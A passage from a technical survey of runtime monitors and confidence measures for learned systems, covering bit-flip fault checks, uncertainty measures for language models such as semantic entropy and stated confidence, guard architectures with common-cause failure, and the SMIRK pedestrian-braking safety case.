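Comparison with a random monitor is useful for driving systems too. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) found that two of the learned monitors it tested, a decision tree and a simple probabilistic classifier, were no better than a random monitor at reducing the hazard from perception errors.

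### A familiar input and a damaged model

Hardware faults are the clearest case of a model in poor health receiving a familiar input. Radiation or electrical interference can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. Many networks store each weight in 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent e, and 23 for the fraction f. For ordinary values, the size of the number is

(1 + f) × 2^(e − 127)

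The number 0.5 has fraction f = 0 and stored exponent e = 126, which is 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first bit of e gives 11111110, or 254, and the value becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the second bit gives e = 62 and a value of about 2.7 × 10^−20, which is practically zero. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes 0.5 to about 0.50000006.

None of these faults changes the image, so a similarity score computed from the image alone stays the same. Some scores computed from the model can be misleadingly high. If the huge weight makes one class's logit far larger than the rest, the maximum softmax probability is 1. Attribution-based confidence can also be 1 if the damaged network gives every altered copy the same answer.

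SafeML might detect such a fault if it compares the inputs in each predicted class with the training data for that class. If a damaged network labels every picture "car", the pictures in that class will no longer resemble the cars in the training data. Comparing all the inputs together would show no change.

### Checking the range of activations

In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) test a simple check for hardware faults. They run training images through a network and record the smallest and largest activations (the values its neurons produce) at various points. When the network is in use, any value outside the recorded range triggers an alarm.

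The researchers flipped one randomly chosen bit at a time, either in a weight or in a value that a neuron had just computed. A silent error occurs when the flipped bit makes the network misclassify an image it would normally classify correctly, with no error message. Precision is the share of alarms that accompanied a silent error rather than a correct prediction, and recall is the share of silent errors that triggered an alarm.

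| Network | Location of the fault | Silent errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Weight | 1.8% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| ResNet-50 | Temporary value | 1.3% | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| VGG-16 | Weight | 2.4% | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| VGG-16 | Temporary value | 1.6% | 0.820 | 1.000 |
| AlexNet | Weight | 2.2% | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| AlexNet | Temporary value | 1.3% | 0.913 | 0.994 |

The check works well because the dangerous faults are extreme. At least 99.5% of the silent errors from damaged weights came from flips in the top exponent bit. A random flip has only a 1 in 32 chance of hitting that bit, so most flips did no harm. The precision and recall apply only to errors caused by bit flips. The check would usually miss an image misclassified by a network whose weights are intact.

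The same check can limit the damage from faults. When Geissler and colleagues injected ten faults per image into the sign and exponent bits of the weights, the networks got at least half of the images wrong. Resetting every out-of-range value to zero reduced the error rate to about 1% or less. Capping the values at the recorded maximum was much less effective in VGG-16 and AlexNet, because a wrong value at the top of the normal range can still cause a wrong output.

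The consequences also depended on where the fault was. In a test with traffic cameras, damaged weights most often made the model mistake other objects for cars, while damaged temporary values most often made it mistake them for background. An automated vehicle may not brake for a pedestrian if its model makes the second kind of error.

A range check, like the monitor of network values in the runway experiment, compares activations with recorded ranges. The size of a violation helps distinguish a fault from an unfamiliar input. Geissler and colleagues reason that a value more than 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) times the recorded maximum must come from a flip of the top exponent bit. An unusual photograph could push a value slightly above the maximum, but not that far. Smaller violations remain ambiguous, and a weight that drops to zero may cause no violation.

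### Checksums and newer models

A checksum can detect small faults that leave every value in its normal range. Suppose a layer computes 0.5a + b and 2a + 3b. The two outputs should add up to 2.5a + 4b, and engineers can store the numbers 2.5 and 4 before the system goes into use. If a and b are both 1, the outputs are 1.5 and 5, which add up to 6.5, the same total that the stored numbers give. If a fault changes the weight 0.5 to zero, the outputs add up to 6 but the stored numbers still give 6.5, so a monitor comparing the two totals can detect the fault.

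*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) tests a checksum for part of a language model and counts any discrepancy above 0.000001 as a detected fault. The checksum measures model health regardless of whether the input is familiar, but it doesn't measure the likelihood of error. The paper does not establish whether such faults would affect the model's answers.

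Researchers disagree about which hardware faults still need attention. *ReaLM* (2025) argues that error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair mistakes, can handle faults in stored data, so it studies only temporary faults in calculation. Geissler and colleagues argue that such memory is not always available because of its cost, and that it usually can't correct several flipped bits at once. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025) also covers attacks that flip bits on purpose, and locates the damage by comparing a model's activations and outputs with those of a clean copy.

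The 2021 results for range checks may not apply to every number format. The 16-bit format float16 has only five exponent bits, and flipping the top one turns 0.5 into 32,768. That is much closer to the values a fault-free network might produce.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into three language models on 13 tasks and found that, in float16, faults in particular exponent bits caused most of the damage. Faults were more harmful while the model was processing the prompt or producing the first piece of its answer than later. They propose generating that first piece twice and comparing the results. This could catch a temporary fault, but a permanently damaged weight could produce the same wrong result both times.

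None of the drift, activation or hardware monitors directly tests whether a prediction is stable. A familiar image close to the boundary between two classes can have ordinary brightness, an activation pattern that matches a stored one, and correct arithmetic, yet a tiny change could still flip its label. The table compares the monitors with attribution-based confidence, which tests stability. Its entries are inferred from what each monitor computes, not measured in an experiment that ran them together.

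| Monitor | Unfamiliar input | Gradual drift | Unstable prediction | Corrupted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeML on all inputs together | Not from one input | Yes, if the measured features change | No | No |
| SafeML on network features | Not from one input | Yes, if the network's features change | No | If it shifts the features |
| Activation patterns | If the pattern is new | As more frequent warnings | Not directly | If it switches monitored neurons |
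| Activation range check | If values leave the range | If values leave the range | No | If values leave the range |
| Checksum | No | No | No | Yes, if the discrepancy exceeds the tolerance |
| Attribution-based confidence | Only if the label changes easily | Only if labels change more easily | Yes | Not if every copy gets the same wrong label |

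## Language models: token probabilities, stated confidence, agreement and internal states

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. A confidence measure therefore has to reduce a string of token probabilities, or a set of differently worded answers, to a single number.

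Some confidence measures need the model's probabilities or internal values, and others need only its text. Companies often sell access to a model without revealing its internals, so their customers can use only the measures that need only text.

### Token probabilities

The simplest measure is the sequence probability, the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Computing it takes almost no extra work, because the model has already produced the token probabilities.

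Every extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities. If "Paris" is a single token with probability 0.9, that answer scores 0.9. A six-token sentence naming the same city scores only 0.74, even if each token has a probability of 0.95. The geometric mean of the token probabilities corrects for length and gives the sentence 0.95. (Perplexity, a common measure, is the inverse of this mean.) But the mean can hide a low probability on an important token. If an answer has nine tokens with probability 0.99 and one, the year of an event, with probability 0.3, the geometric mean is still 0.88.

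*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that token probabilities also mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording. A model might answer a question about France with "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% and "France's capital Paris" 30%. No single wording has a probability above 40%, even though every answer names the same city.

Claim-conditioned probability is meant to remove uncertainty about wording. At each token, it considers the alternatives to which the model also gave high probability and excludes those that would neither preserve nor contradict the claim. It then calculates what share of the remaining probability belongs to tokens that preserve the claim. Suppose a biography reads "born in 1950", and the probabilities at the last token were 0.5 for "1950", 0.2 for "1951" and 0.3 for "Paris". The method excludes "Paris" because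 it reflects uncertainty about which fact to mention rather than about the year, so the score rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) tested this measure on biographies in four languages. On English text from Mistral 7B, a small open model, it separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the probability of the claim's tokens. It ranked first or tied for first in all five combinations of model and language, but its AUROC for Chinese was only 0.61.

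All these measures describe how likely a text is as a continuation of the prompt, not how likely it is to be true. A misconception that appears often in the training data can get a high probability.

### Stated confidence

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number or in words. If the model uses words, software has to convert them to a number, for example "I am not very sure" to 0.3. In a more elaborate version, the user asks for several candidate answers and "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1.

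The confidence a language model states is generated text. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) warns that it may reflect a style of communication learned in training. The paper tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The model answered 26% correctly, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 64 percentage points. Its stated confidence was still somewhat useful for ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.732. Asking for several candidate answers reduced the gap to 20 points and raised the AUROC to 0.797.

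A measure called P(True) combines self-assessment with token probabilities. It is the probability that a model assigns to the token "True" when prompted to judge whether its own answer is true. Computing it requires an extra run of the model. Vashurin and colleagues found that P(True) was mostly no better than random on two fairly small models, but suggest that larger ones may do better.

Stated confidence and P(True) are both meant to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. But the same model writes the answer and assesses it, so whatever causes a mistake can also cause a high score for the wrong answer.

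### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model gives different answers each time it receives the same question, they can't all be right. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a measure in three steps.

1. Generate several answers to the same prompt, ten in their main tests.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which a language model or a specialised classifier decides.
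3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p.

In the version that needs only text, p is the share of answers in each group. The standard version also uses the answers' token probabilities.

Suppose ten answers fall into three meanings, with seven, two and one answers. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

in units called nats. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0, whether they are right or wrong. A model that repeats the same mistake ten times therefore gets the best possible score.

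Other summaries of agreement don't always rank questions in the same order. One is the average similarity over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. In this table, the similarity is 1 for two answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise.

| Size of each group | Semantic entropy | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
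| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 0.10 |

Semantic entropy gives more confidence to the question with an even split between two answers, while average similarity gives more to the question where seven answers agree. Both measures also apply to the whole question, so the entropy would still be 0.80 if the system returned the answer that occurred only once in ten.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly tests its stability, so agreement among its answers is a measure of model health in the narrow sense. It helps detect the errors that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names it correctly and sometimes gives a similar-looking wrong name. They say the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common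 misconception.

The result depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. At a temperature near zero, the model would give almost the same answer every time and appear confident about everything.

Grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service was launched, and some answers gave the full date while others gave only the year. The full date implies the year, but the year does not imply the full date, so the method put them in separate groups and treated a correct answer as a confabulation.

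Long answers need another step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then measured agreement on the answers to those questions.

### Classifiers trained on hidden states

A model's hidden states are the numbers it computes internally while producing each token, like the features of an image classifier. Researchers can collect hidden states from answers marked right or wrong and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The probe estimates the likelihood of error from a single run of the model. But like a learned stereo measure, it may do badly on material unlike its training examples.

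*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) tested how well probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to reason step by step, work on data they were not trained on. Probes trained on either of two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, worked well on the other. The probes' probabilities were less well calibrated on AIME, a harder set of problems. Probes did not transfer reliably between logical reasoning and mathematics, even though both involve step-by-step arguments.

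Farquhar and colleagues found a similar weakness in question answering. Their probe was worse at predicting errors when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. On average, semantic entropy predicted errors better than the probe even when the probe was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset.

*SAPLMA*, a probe by Azaria and Mitchell, had seemed able to tell true statements from false ones. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) trained and tested it on statements that a language model had generated from trivia questions. The probe's accuracy was too low for practical use, and adjusting the threshold did not help. Domain shift alone can't explain the failure, because the training and test statements were of the same kind. One possible explanation is that a model's own false statements look more plausible, both in their wording and in the model's internal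 states, than those in the original dataset.

### Distance from reference data

An input-similarity measure for a language model would have to compare the prompt with the training data, which many developers do not disclose.

Access to the training data would not solve the problem. Storing hidden states for an enormous collection of text, and searching them for every prompt, would require a lot of memory and computation. A summary such as an average and a covariance matrix would require less, but it would describe no particular subject well because the text is so varied, including recipes, computer code and court rulings. The data may also lack the answer to a question even when they contain similar wording. For example, a question about a drug approved last month may closely resemble thousands of training questions about older drugs.

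Researchers therefore substitute a smaller reference set for the model's training data. Vashurin and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each benchmark's own training set and measured the Mahalanobis distance to them. A variant subtracts the distance to a large collection of general text, so that a prompt does not count as novel merely because its writing is unusual. Both versions measure similarity to the examples the researchers chose, which may be very different from the data used to train the model.

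The distances were close to or worse than random at finding errors on most tasks. But this was not a fair test of their use in an environmental guard, because the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the reference examples and there was little novelty to detect. Vashurin and colleagues also averaged the hidden states over the generated answer, so the distance reflected the model's output as well as the prompt. A guard meant to stop an unfamiliar prompt before the model answers would need a different calculation.

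### How task and answer length change the ranking

The LM-Polygraph benchmark compares these families on question answering, mathematics, translation and summarization. Its main metric, the prediction rejection ratio, measures how much of the gap between a random ranking (0) and a perfect one (1) a method closes, as in the stereo comparison. A negative value means the method's ranking is worse than random.

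The table gives results for Stable LM 2 12B, an open model. SAR weights words and answers by their relevance to the meaning, so it uses both token probabilities and agreement.

| Measure | Questions about a passage | Trivia | Multiple choice | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
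| Semantic entropy | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Average similarity | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| SAR | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| P(True) | −0.01 | 0.13 | −0.29 | 0.29 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.03 | −0.14 | −0.02 | 0.29 |

Average similarity leads on the two open-ended tasks, and sequence probability leads on multiple choice. A multiple-choice answer may be a single letter, so differences in wording don't distort its probability. Repeated answers also provide less information when there are only a few possible letters. In mathematics, the best of all the measures was a combination of Mahalanobis distance and token probabilities, at 0.50.

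With GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, the best agreement measure scored higher than the best form of stated confidence on trivia (0.60 versus 0.55) but lower on multiple choice (0.32 versus 0.44).

Vashurin and colleagues also grouped the answers from two models by length, combining all the tasks.

| Measure | 1–2 characters | 25–85 characters | 211–1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
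| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Average similarity | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

They recommend token probabilities for short answers and agreement for longer ones. The advice fits what the measures compute, but the table probably exaggerates how well agreement works on long answers. Average similarity scored 0.78 on answers of 139 to 210 characters, but no higher than 0.41 on mathematics, translation or summaries separately. The difference may come from combining tasks, because the models' translations had average quality scores above 0.8 and their summaries below 0.1. A measure could therefore score well on the combined answers by giving summaries less confidence than translations, even if it could not tell good translations from bad ones.

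### Who marks the answers

Testing a confidence measure requires a rule for deciding which answers are right. Exact text matching would reject a correct answer that is worded differently. ROUGE-L, an older metric, counts shared sequences of words, but it gives a high score to an answer that differs from the correct one only by the word "not". AlignScore and COMET instead use trained models to compare the answer with a reference.

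The choice can reverse the ranking. In this table, the token-based measure for summaries compares token probabilities with and without the source text, while the one for translation averages the entropy of the model's probabilities across tokens.

| Test | Marking rule | Token-based measure | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Stable LM | ROUGE-L | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Summaries, Stable LM | AlignScore | 0.04 | 0.30 |
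| French to English, Mistral | COMET | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| French to English, Mistral | AlignScore | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Only the marks differ between rules; the generated texts and their confidence values stay the same. AlignScore may favour average similarity because both use a model to judge whether two texts agree in content. If the two models make the same mistakes, a test will count some of those mistakes as good confidence estimates.

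Many newer studies use a language model to mark outputs. Vashurin and colleagues found that GPT-4's marks for the biographies matched human marks on 98% of the English claims and 89% of the Arabic, Russian and Chinese ones. When one mark in nine is wrong, a small difference between two confidence measures is weak evidence that one is better.

### Newer models

Wang and Zhang compared 24 measures that need only a model's text. For open-ended questions, they used three datasets and four models, with 500 questions for each combination of dataset and model. GPT-5.1 marked the answers. They used AUROC to score how well the measures separated right answers from wrong ones.

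| Measure | Trivia, Qwen3-4B | Trivia, GPT-5-mini | Passages, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, asked once | 0.737 | 0.787 | 0.668 | 0.722 |
| Semantic entropy, 5 answers | 0.810 | 0.708 | 0.792 | 0.761 |
| Candidate probabilities, averaged over 5 runs | 0.830 | 0.863 | 0.822 | 0.825 |
| DiNCo | 0.818 | 0.780 | 0.860 | 0.817 |
| SteerConf | 0.887 | 0.773 | 0.801 | 0.826 |

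The two trivia columns use the same dataset, but the measures rank differently for each model. All 11 measures based on repeated answers did better than asking the model once for its confidence when the model was Qwen3-4B, but asking once narrowly beat all 11 with GPT-5-mini. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini varies its wording more, which makes matching answers look different.

DiNCo, the best measure on questions about passages, combines agreement with a correction to stated confidence. The correction uses the model's stated confidence in rival answers. If the model's stated confidence is 0.8 in one answer and 0.8 in another that contradicts it, the correction lowers the first score to about 0.5.

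SteerConf has the highest average. It sends the same question with prompts that call for different degrees of caution, then multiplies three numbers: the average stated confidence, a factor that falls as the stated confidences vary more, and the share of prompts that produced the most common answer. Suppose three prompts produce the same answer with confidences of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The average is 0.8, the variation factor is 0.83 and the share is 1, so the score is 0.66. If one answer differed, the share would be two thirds and the score would be 0.44.

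The SteerConf score can never exceed the average stated confidence, which makes its scale hard to interpret. With SteerConf, GPT-5-mini answered 96.4% of questions about passages correctly, but the score differed from its accuracy by 44 percentage points on average. Wang and Zhang think the model reacts too strongly to the most cautious prompt. With Qwen3-30B on the same dataset, the gap was only 5 points. An engineer who reused Qwen3-30B's threshold for GPT-5-mini would probably reject many correct answers. Asking GPT-5-mini for its confidence once reduced the gap to 1 point but ranked the answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.682 against 0.776 for SteerConf.

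High accuracy also makes these rankings less certain. At 96.4% accuracy, a model gets only 18 of 500 test questions wrong, so changing the confidence of one wrong answer can move the AUROC by up to 0.056, which is larger than many of the gaps between measures.

### The case for semantic entropy

The best evidence that one measure works across tasks comes from Farquhar and colleagues. They tested six models on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, questions typed into Google and mathematical word problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning, and 0.687 for the hidden-state probe. Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across three families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

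Two features of the test strengthen this result. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, so it has no training set that a new subject could differ from. The researchers also counted every wrong answer as an error, including consistent wrong answers, which the method cannot detect.

But all 30 combinations used answers about a sentence long, which suit agreement measures well. On multiple-choice questions in the LM-Polygraph benchmark, semantic entropy scored less than half as high as sequence probability with Stable LM. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested semantic entropy on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and found an AUROC of 0.769 on one benchmark and 0.540 on another. The second figure has a margin of error of 0.041, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. The model was wrong so often on that benchmark that no ranking of its answers could have made it useful.

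Newer agreement measures have also outperformed semantic entropy, which ranked 10th of the 11 measures based on repeated answers in Wang and Zhang's comparison. The differences were small, with average scores ranging from 0.756 to 0.783, and using five answers instead of ten may have put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. Five answers can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so many questions get the same entropy and the measure cannot rank them.

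The case for using SteerConf and the averaged candidate probabilities on open-ended questions is now stronger. Their average AUROCs are practically equal, at 0.826 and 0.825, and both methods combine stated confidence with repeated runs. The combination helps most when a model states high confidence in answers that change from run to run, but it can't help when the model states high confidence in the same wrong answer every time.

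A different model might catch those errors. Wang and Zhang describe work by Xue and colleagues, who argue that methods that compare a model's answers with one another may already be close to their performance limit. Xue and colleagues instead compared the model's answer with a second model's, and found that even a weaker second model adds useful information. However, if both models learned the same misconception from similar training data, they will agree on the wrong answer, which is also a common-cause failure.

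## A pedestrian-braking safety case and the division of work between guards

Common-cause failures also matter when engineers put a guard around a learned component in a vehicle. The architecture in the Adelard report divides the work among three kinds of guard, each of which monitors something different.

The general idea comes from outside machine learning. Nuclear power plants, for example, have protection systems that are simpler than the systems they protect, so engineers can check them more thoroughly. Bloomfield and colleagues apply the same idea to a "sensor" made up of a camera and a model that recognises objects.

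| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental guard | Watches for unfamiliar conditions | A photocell detects that it is too dark for a drone to fly |
| Health guard | Watches the model | Software detects unusual activity in the network |
| Behaviour guard | Compares inputs and outputs with known limits | Software detects a speed too high for the weather |
| Recovery action | Returns the system to safety | The vehicle slows down, stops or goes back to its starting point |

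An assurance case for this design needs evidence that the sensor works well enough, that the guards detect when the system is leaving its permitted conditions, and that the recovery action works in time. It also needs an argument that these parts are safe together. A behaviour guard, for instance, can miss an unstable model, because when a tiny change in the picture flips the answer from one plausible object to another, both answers may be within the permitted limits.

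Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example, because the guards need stronger assurance than the sensor and a learned guard may be impossible to verify. But they also suggest using learned confidence for an environmental guard, which breaks this rule because the network itself produces that confidence.

### Common-cause failure

Confidence computed inside a model is weak evidence on its own because it shares the model's weaknesses, so Bloomfield and colleagues call for a separate guard on the state of the model. They suggest attribution-based confidence for that guard, but it runs the same network on altered copies of the same picture, so it still depends on the same camera and weights as the model.

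In their example, two cameras with different recognition algorithms each find 85% of vehicles. If the failures are independent, both cameras miss a vehicle about 2% of the time (0.15 × 0.15). If they fail on the same vehicles, both miss 15%, and the second camera adds nothing.

Voting has the same weakness. If five independent sensors each find 90% of objects, a majority vote finds 99.1%. But if 5% of objects are of a kind missing from all five training sets, and every sensor misses them, the vote can find at most 95%. Adding more sensors with the same gap would not raise that limit.

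Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving the guard a different type of input or running it on a different computer. The choice depends on the cause of the shared failures, because a separate computer doesn't help with an object that no model has learned, and new training data don't help with a power failure. If some dependence remains, the calculation in the assurance case must include a justified estimate of it.

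### Retraining and other reasons for doubt

Engineers have to find a new threshold each time they retrain a model with learned confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this may be impractical for some applications.

Test results from before the retraining may look like evidence that the old threshold still works. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, discuss a similar case, in which engineers validated a testing tool on the previous version of a system. They ask how well the evidence, e, distinguishes the claim, c, from its opposite, ¬c. One measure of this is

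(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

Suppose the old model passed its test, and was 90% likely to pass whether or not the threshold suits the new model. The measure is then 0, so the result is no evidence about the new model. Now suppose the new model passes a fresh test, which it had a 90% chance of passing if the threshold is suitable and a 10% chance if it is not. The measure is then 0.8. Old results often fall between these two values because the models are related. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements rather than exact numbers.

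Updates can also leave several versions of a model on the road at once, especially if the developer introduces them in stages, as Bloomfield and colleagues suggest. Each version then needs a threshold justified for that version.

Bloomfield and Rushby call a reason for doubting a claim a "defeater". The Adelard report lists many defeaters for guards, some of them from workshops with outside experts. The following are the most relevant to confidence measures.

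| Reason for doubt | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| Engineers have not validated the confidence measure well enough | Independent review and analysis |
| The guard and the sensor fail together | Different inputs or computers, or a calculation that allows for dependence |
| The guard raises too many alarms, or too few | Analysis of false alarms and misses across the whole system |
| The system can leave its permitted conditions undetected | Clearer operating limits, more testing, restrictions on use |
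| Tests do not cover all the permitted conditions | More tests |
| Engineers cannot fully verify a learned guard | Simpler algorithms, or a claim about reliability instead of correctness |
| The guard takes too long | A simpler guard, and an alert when it falls behind |
| The guard becomes outdated as the sensor or its surroundings change | A process for managing changes |

An attacker could also lower the confidence, forcing the system to stop or run in a restricted mode even though its predictions are right.

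### What the standards leave open

Two road-vehicle standards divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a corrupted memory chip. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as built but isn't good enough, such as an undamaged network that misclassifies a cone as a person. A check for hardware faults mainly supports a safety case under ISO 26262, and a check for unfamiliar objects mainly supports one under ISO 21448.

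Under ISO 21448, developers identify the conditions that trigger hazards, test the known ones, search for unknown ones, and change the design if too much risk remains. They decide for themselves what evidence is sufficient. Bloomfield and colleagues cite UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as part of a wider trend towards setting objectives without prescribing how to meet them. ISO has since published ISO/PAS 8800, which is specific to artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

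AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives developers more detailed help, including templates for the argument and a list of 34 items of evidence. In the template for errors during operation, the developer has to argue that the system monitors erroneous inputs and outputs sufficiently and responds to them acceptably.

### SMIRK

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, used AMLAS to write a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and they warn against using it in a real vehicle. It may operate only on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. SMIRK works in five steps.

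1. A radar detects an object, and software estimates the time to a collision.
2. If that time is less than four seconds, a version of the object detector YOLO looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If YOLO finds one, an out-of-distribution detector checks whether the object resembles the training data.
4. A set of rules checks for impossibilities, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the object passes these checks, the car brakes at full power.

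The out-of-distribution detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. It usually reconstructs familiar pictures better than unfamiliar ones. SMIRK's autoencoder compresses the picture by about 97%, and the detector rejects the object if the average squared error of the reconstruction is above 0.004. This error is an input-similarity measure with its sign reversed, since a higher error suggests a less familiar picture. The rules in the fourth step act as a behaviour guard, and SMIRK has no health guard.

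The design reflects an analysis of two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason, which Borg and colleagues call "ghost braking". The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but has no chance to counteract ghost braking. Borg and colleagues use the autoencoder to prevent ghost braking, so it can only respond to an unfamiliar object by stopping the car from braking automatically. This means it can prevent braking for a pedestrian SMIRK has detected, but can't trigger braking for one SMIRK has missed.

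### Failures the autoencoder cannot reveal

The autoencoder runs only after YOLO has reported a pedestrian, so a pedestrian that YOLO misses goes unnoticed, however strange the image is. The same happens if the radar misses the pedestrian or a hardware fault stops YOLO from detecting anyone. An object that looks enough like a pedestrian can pass both checks.

The autoencoder also doesn't run when an object is less than 10 metres away, because it could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at that range. If the gap closes at a constant 9 km/h, an object 10 metres away is four seconds from a collision. At higher speeds, the first check therefore takes place further away, unless the object appears suddenly.

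An early version examined the whole camera image. Borg and colleagues found it promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not reject the simple shapes they used as unfamiliar objects, because the background dominated the reconstruction error. The final version examines only the area inside YOLO's box. It is better at rejecting unfamiliar objects but no longer provides a general check on visibility. If fog hid a pedestrian from YOLO, there would be no box to examine.

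Comparing YOLO's output with other data can reveal some of these failures. If the radar reports an object on a collision course and YOLO finds no pedestrian, the object may be a box, or YOLO may have missed someone. Braking every time would bring back ghost braking, but a warning to the driver would do less harm when the object is only a box. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a more general approach, in which a system predicts what each sensor should detect next and investigates any mismatch. Such a system could detect that a pedestrian had vanished between one image and the next.

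### What the tests found

Borg and colleagues trained YOLO and the autoencoder on simulated images of three pedestrians: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business-casual clothes and a man in a business suit. The training data also included a few images of cylinders. Engineers who had not developed the model then tested it on a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids. These are the results with and without the autoencoder.

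| Measurement | Limit | YOLO alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m | – | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | – | 210 | 2,972 |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Share of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Runs of five images with at least two misses within 80 m | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

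YOLO alone produced too many false detections. The autoencoder solved that problem by removing 307 of them within 80 metres, but it added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, where there is less time to react.

The construction worker, the only man in this test, accounts for 92% of the added misses. The autoencoder rejected 2,546 of YOLO's correct detections of him, compared with 203 of children and 13 of women. It probably rejected his because he looked unlike the pedestrians in the training data. A perfect novelty detector could do the same, since YOLO can correctly detect a pedestrian who looks unfamiliar.

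The developers had seen no sign of this in their own earlier test, which used a woman in casual clothes and a man in business-casual clothes. In that test, the autoencoder added only 20 misses within 80 metres. The later test was more informative because other engineers ran it and it included a different kind of pedestrian.

The ratio of nine added misses to each false detection removed depends on the mix of images. The independent test had about 200 images with a pedestrian for each image of a cube or pyramid. Subtracting the results for people from the totals shows that YOLO produced 456 false detections in 1,000 images of these shapes, and the autoencoder rejected them all. The ratio would be better in a test with a larger share of shapes. But Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator provides little variety in objects that aren't pedestrians, so the autoencoder's success with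 cubes is little evidence that it would also reject animals or road signs.

The last row of the table contains a discrepancy. The written requirement is that in 99% of runs of five images, SMIRK should miss the pedestrian at most once. This allows two or more misses in 1% of runs, but the table of results in the safety case allows them in 3%. With the autoencoder, the figure was 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. YOLO alone would have met both. Borg and colleagues conclude that the component met all its requirements.

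Once the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK treats that object as unfamiliar from then on, whatever later images show. This is sensible for a cube, but it means that a construction worker wrongly rejected in one image stays rejected even if an image a tenth of a second later would have passed.

In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and braking hardly slowed the car before it hit them. SMIRK never braked for the shapes in another 13 scenarios. It also passed when Borg and colleagues repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings.

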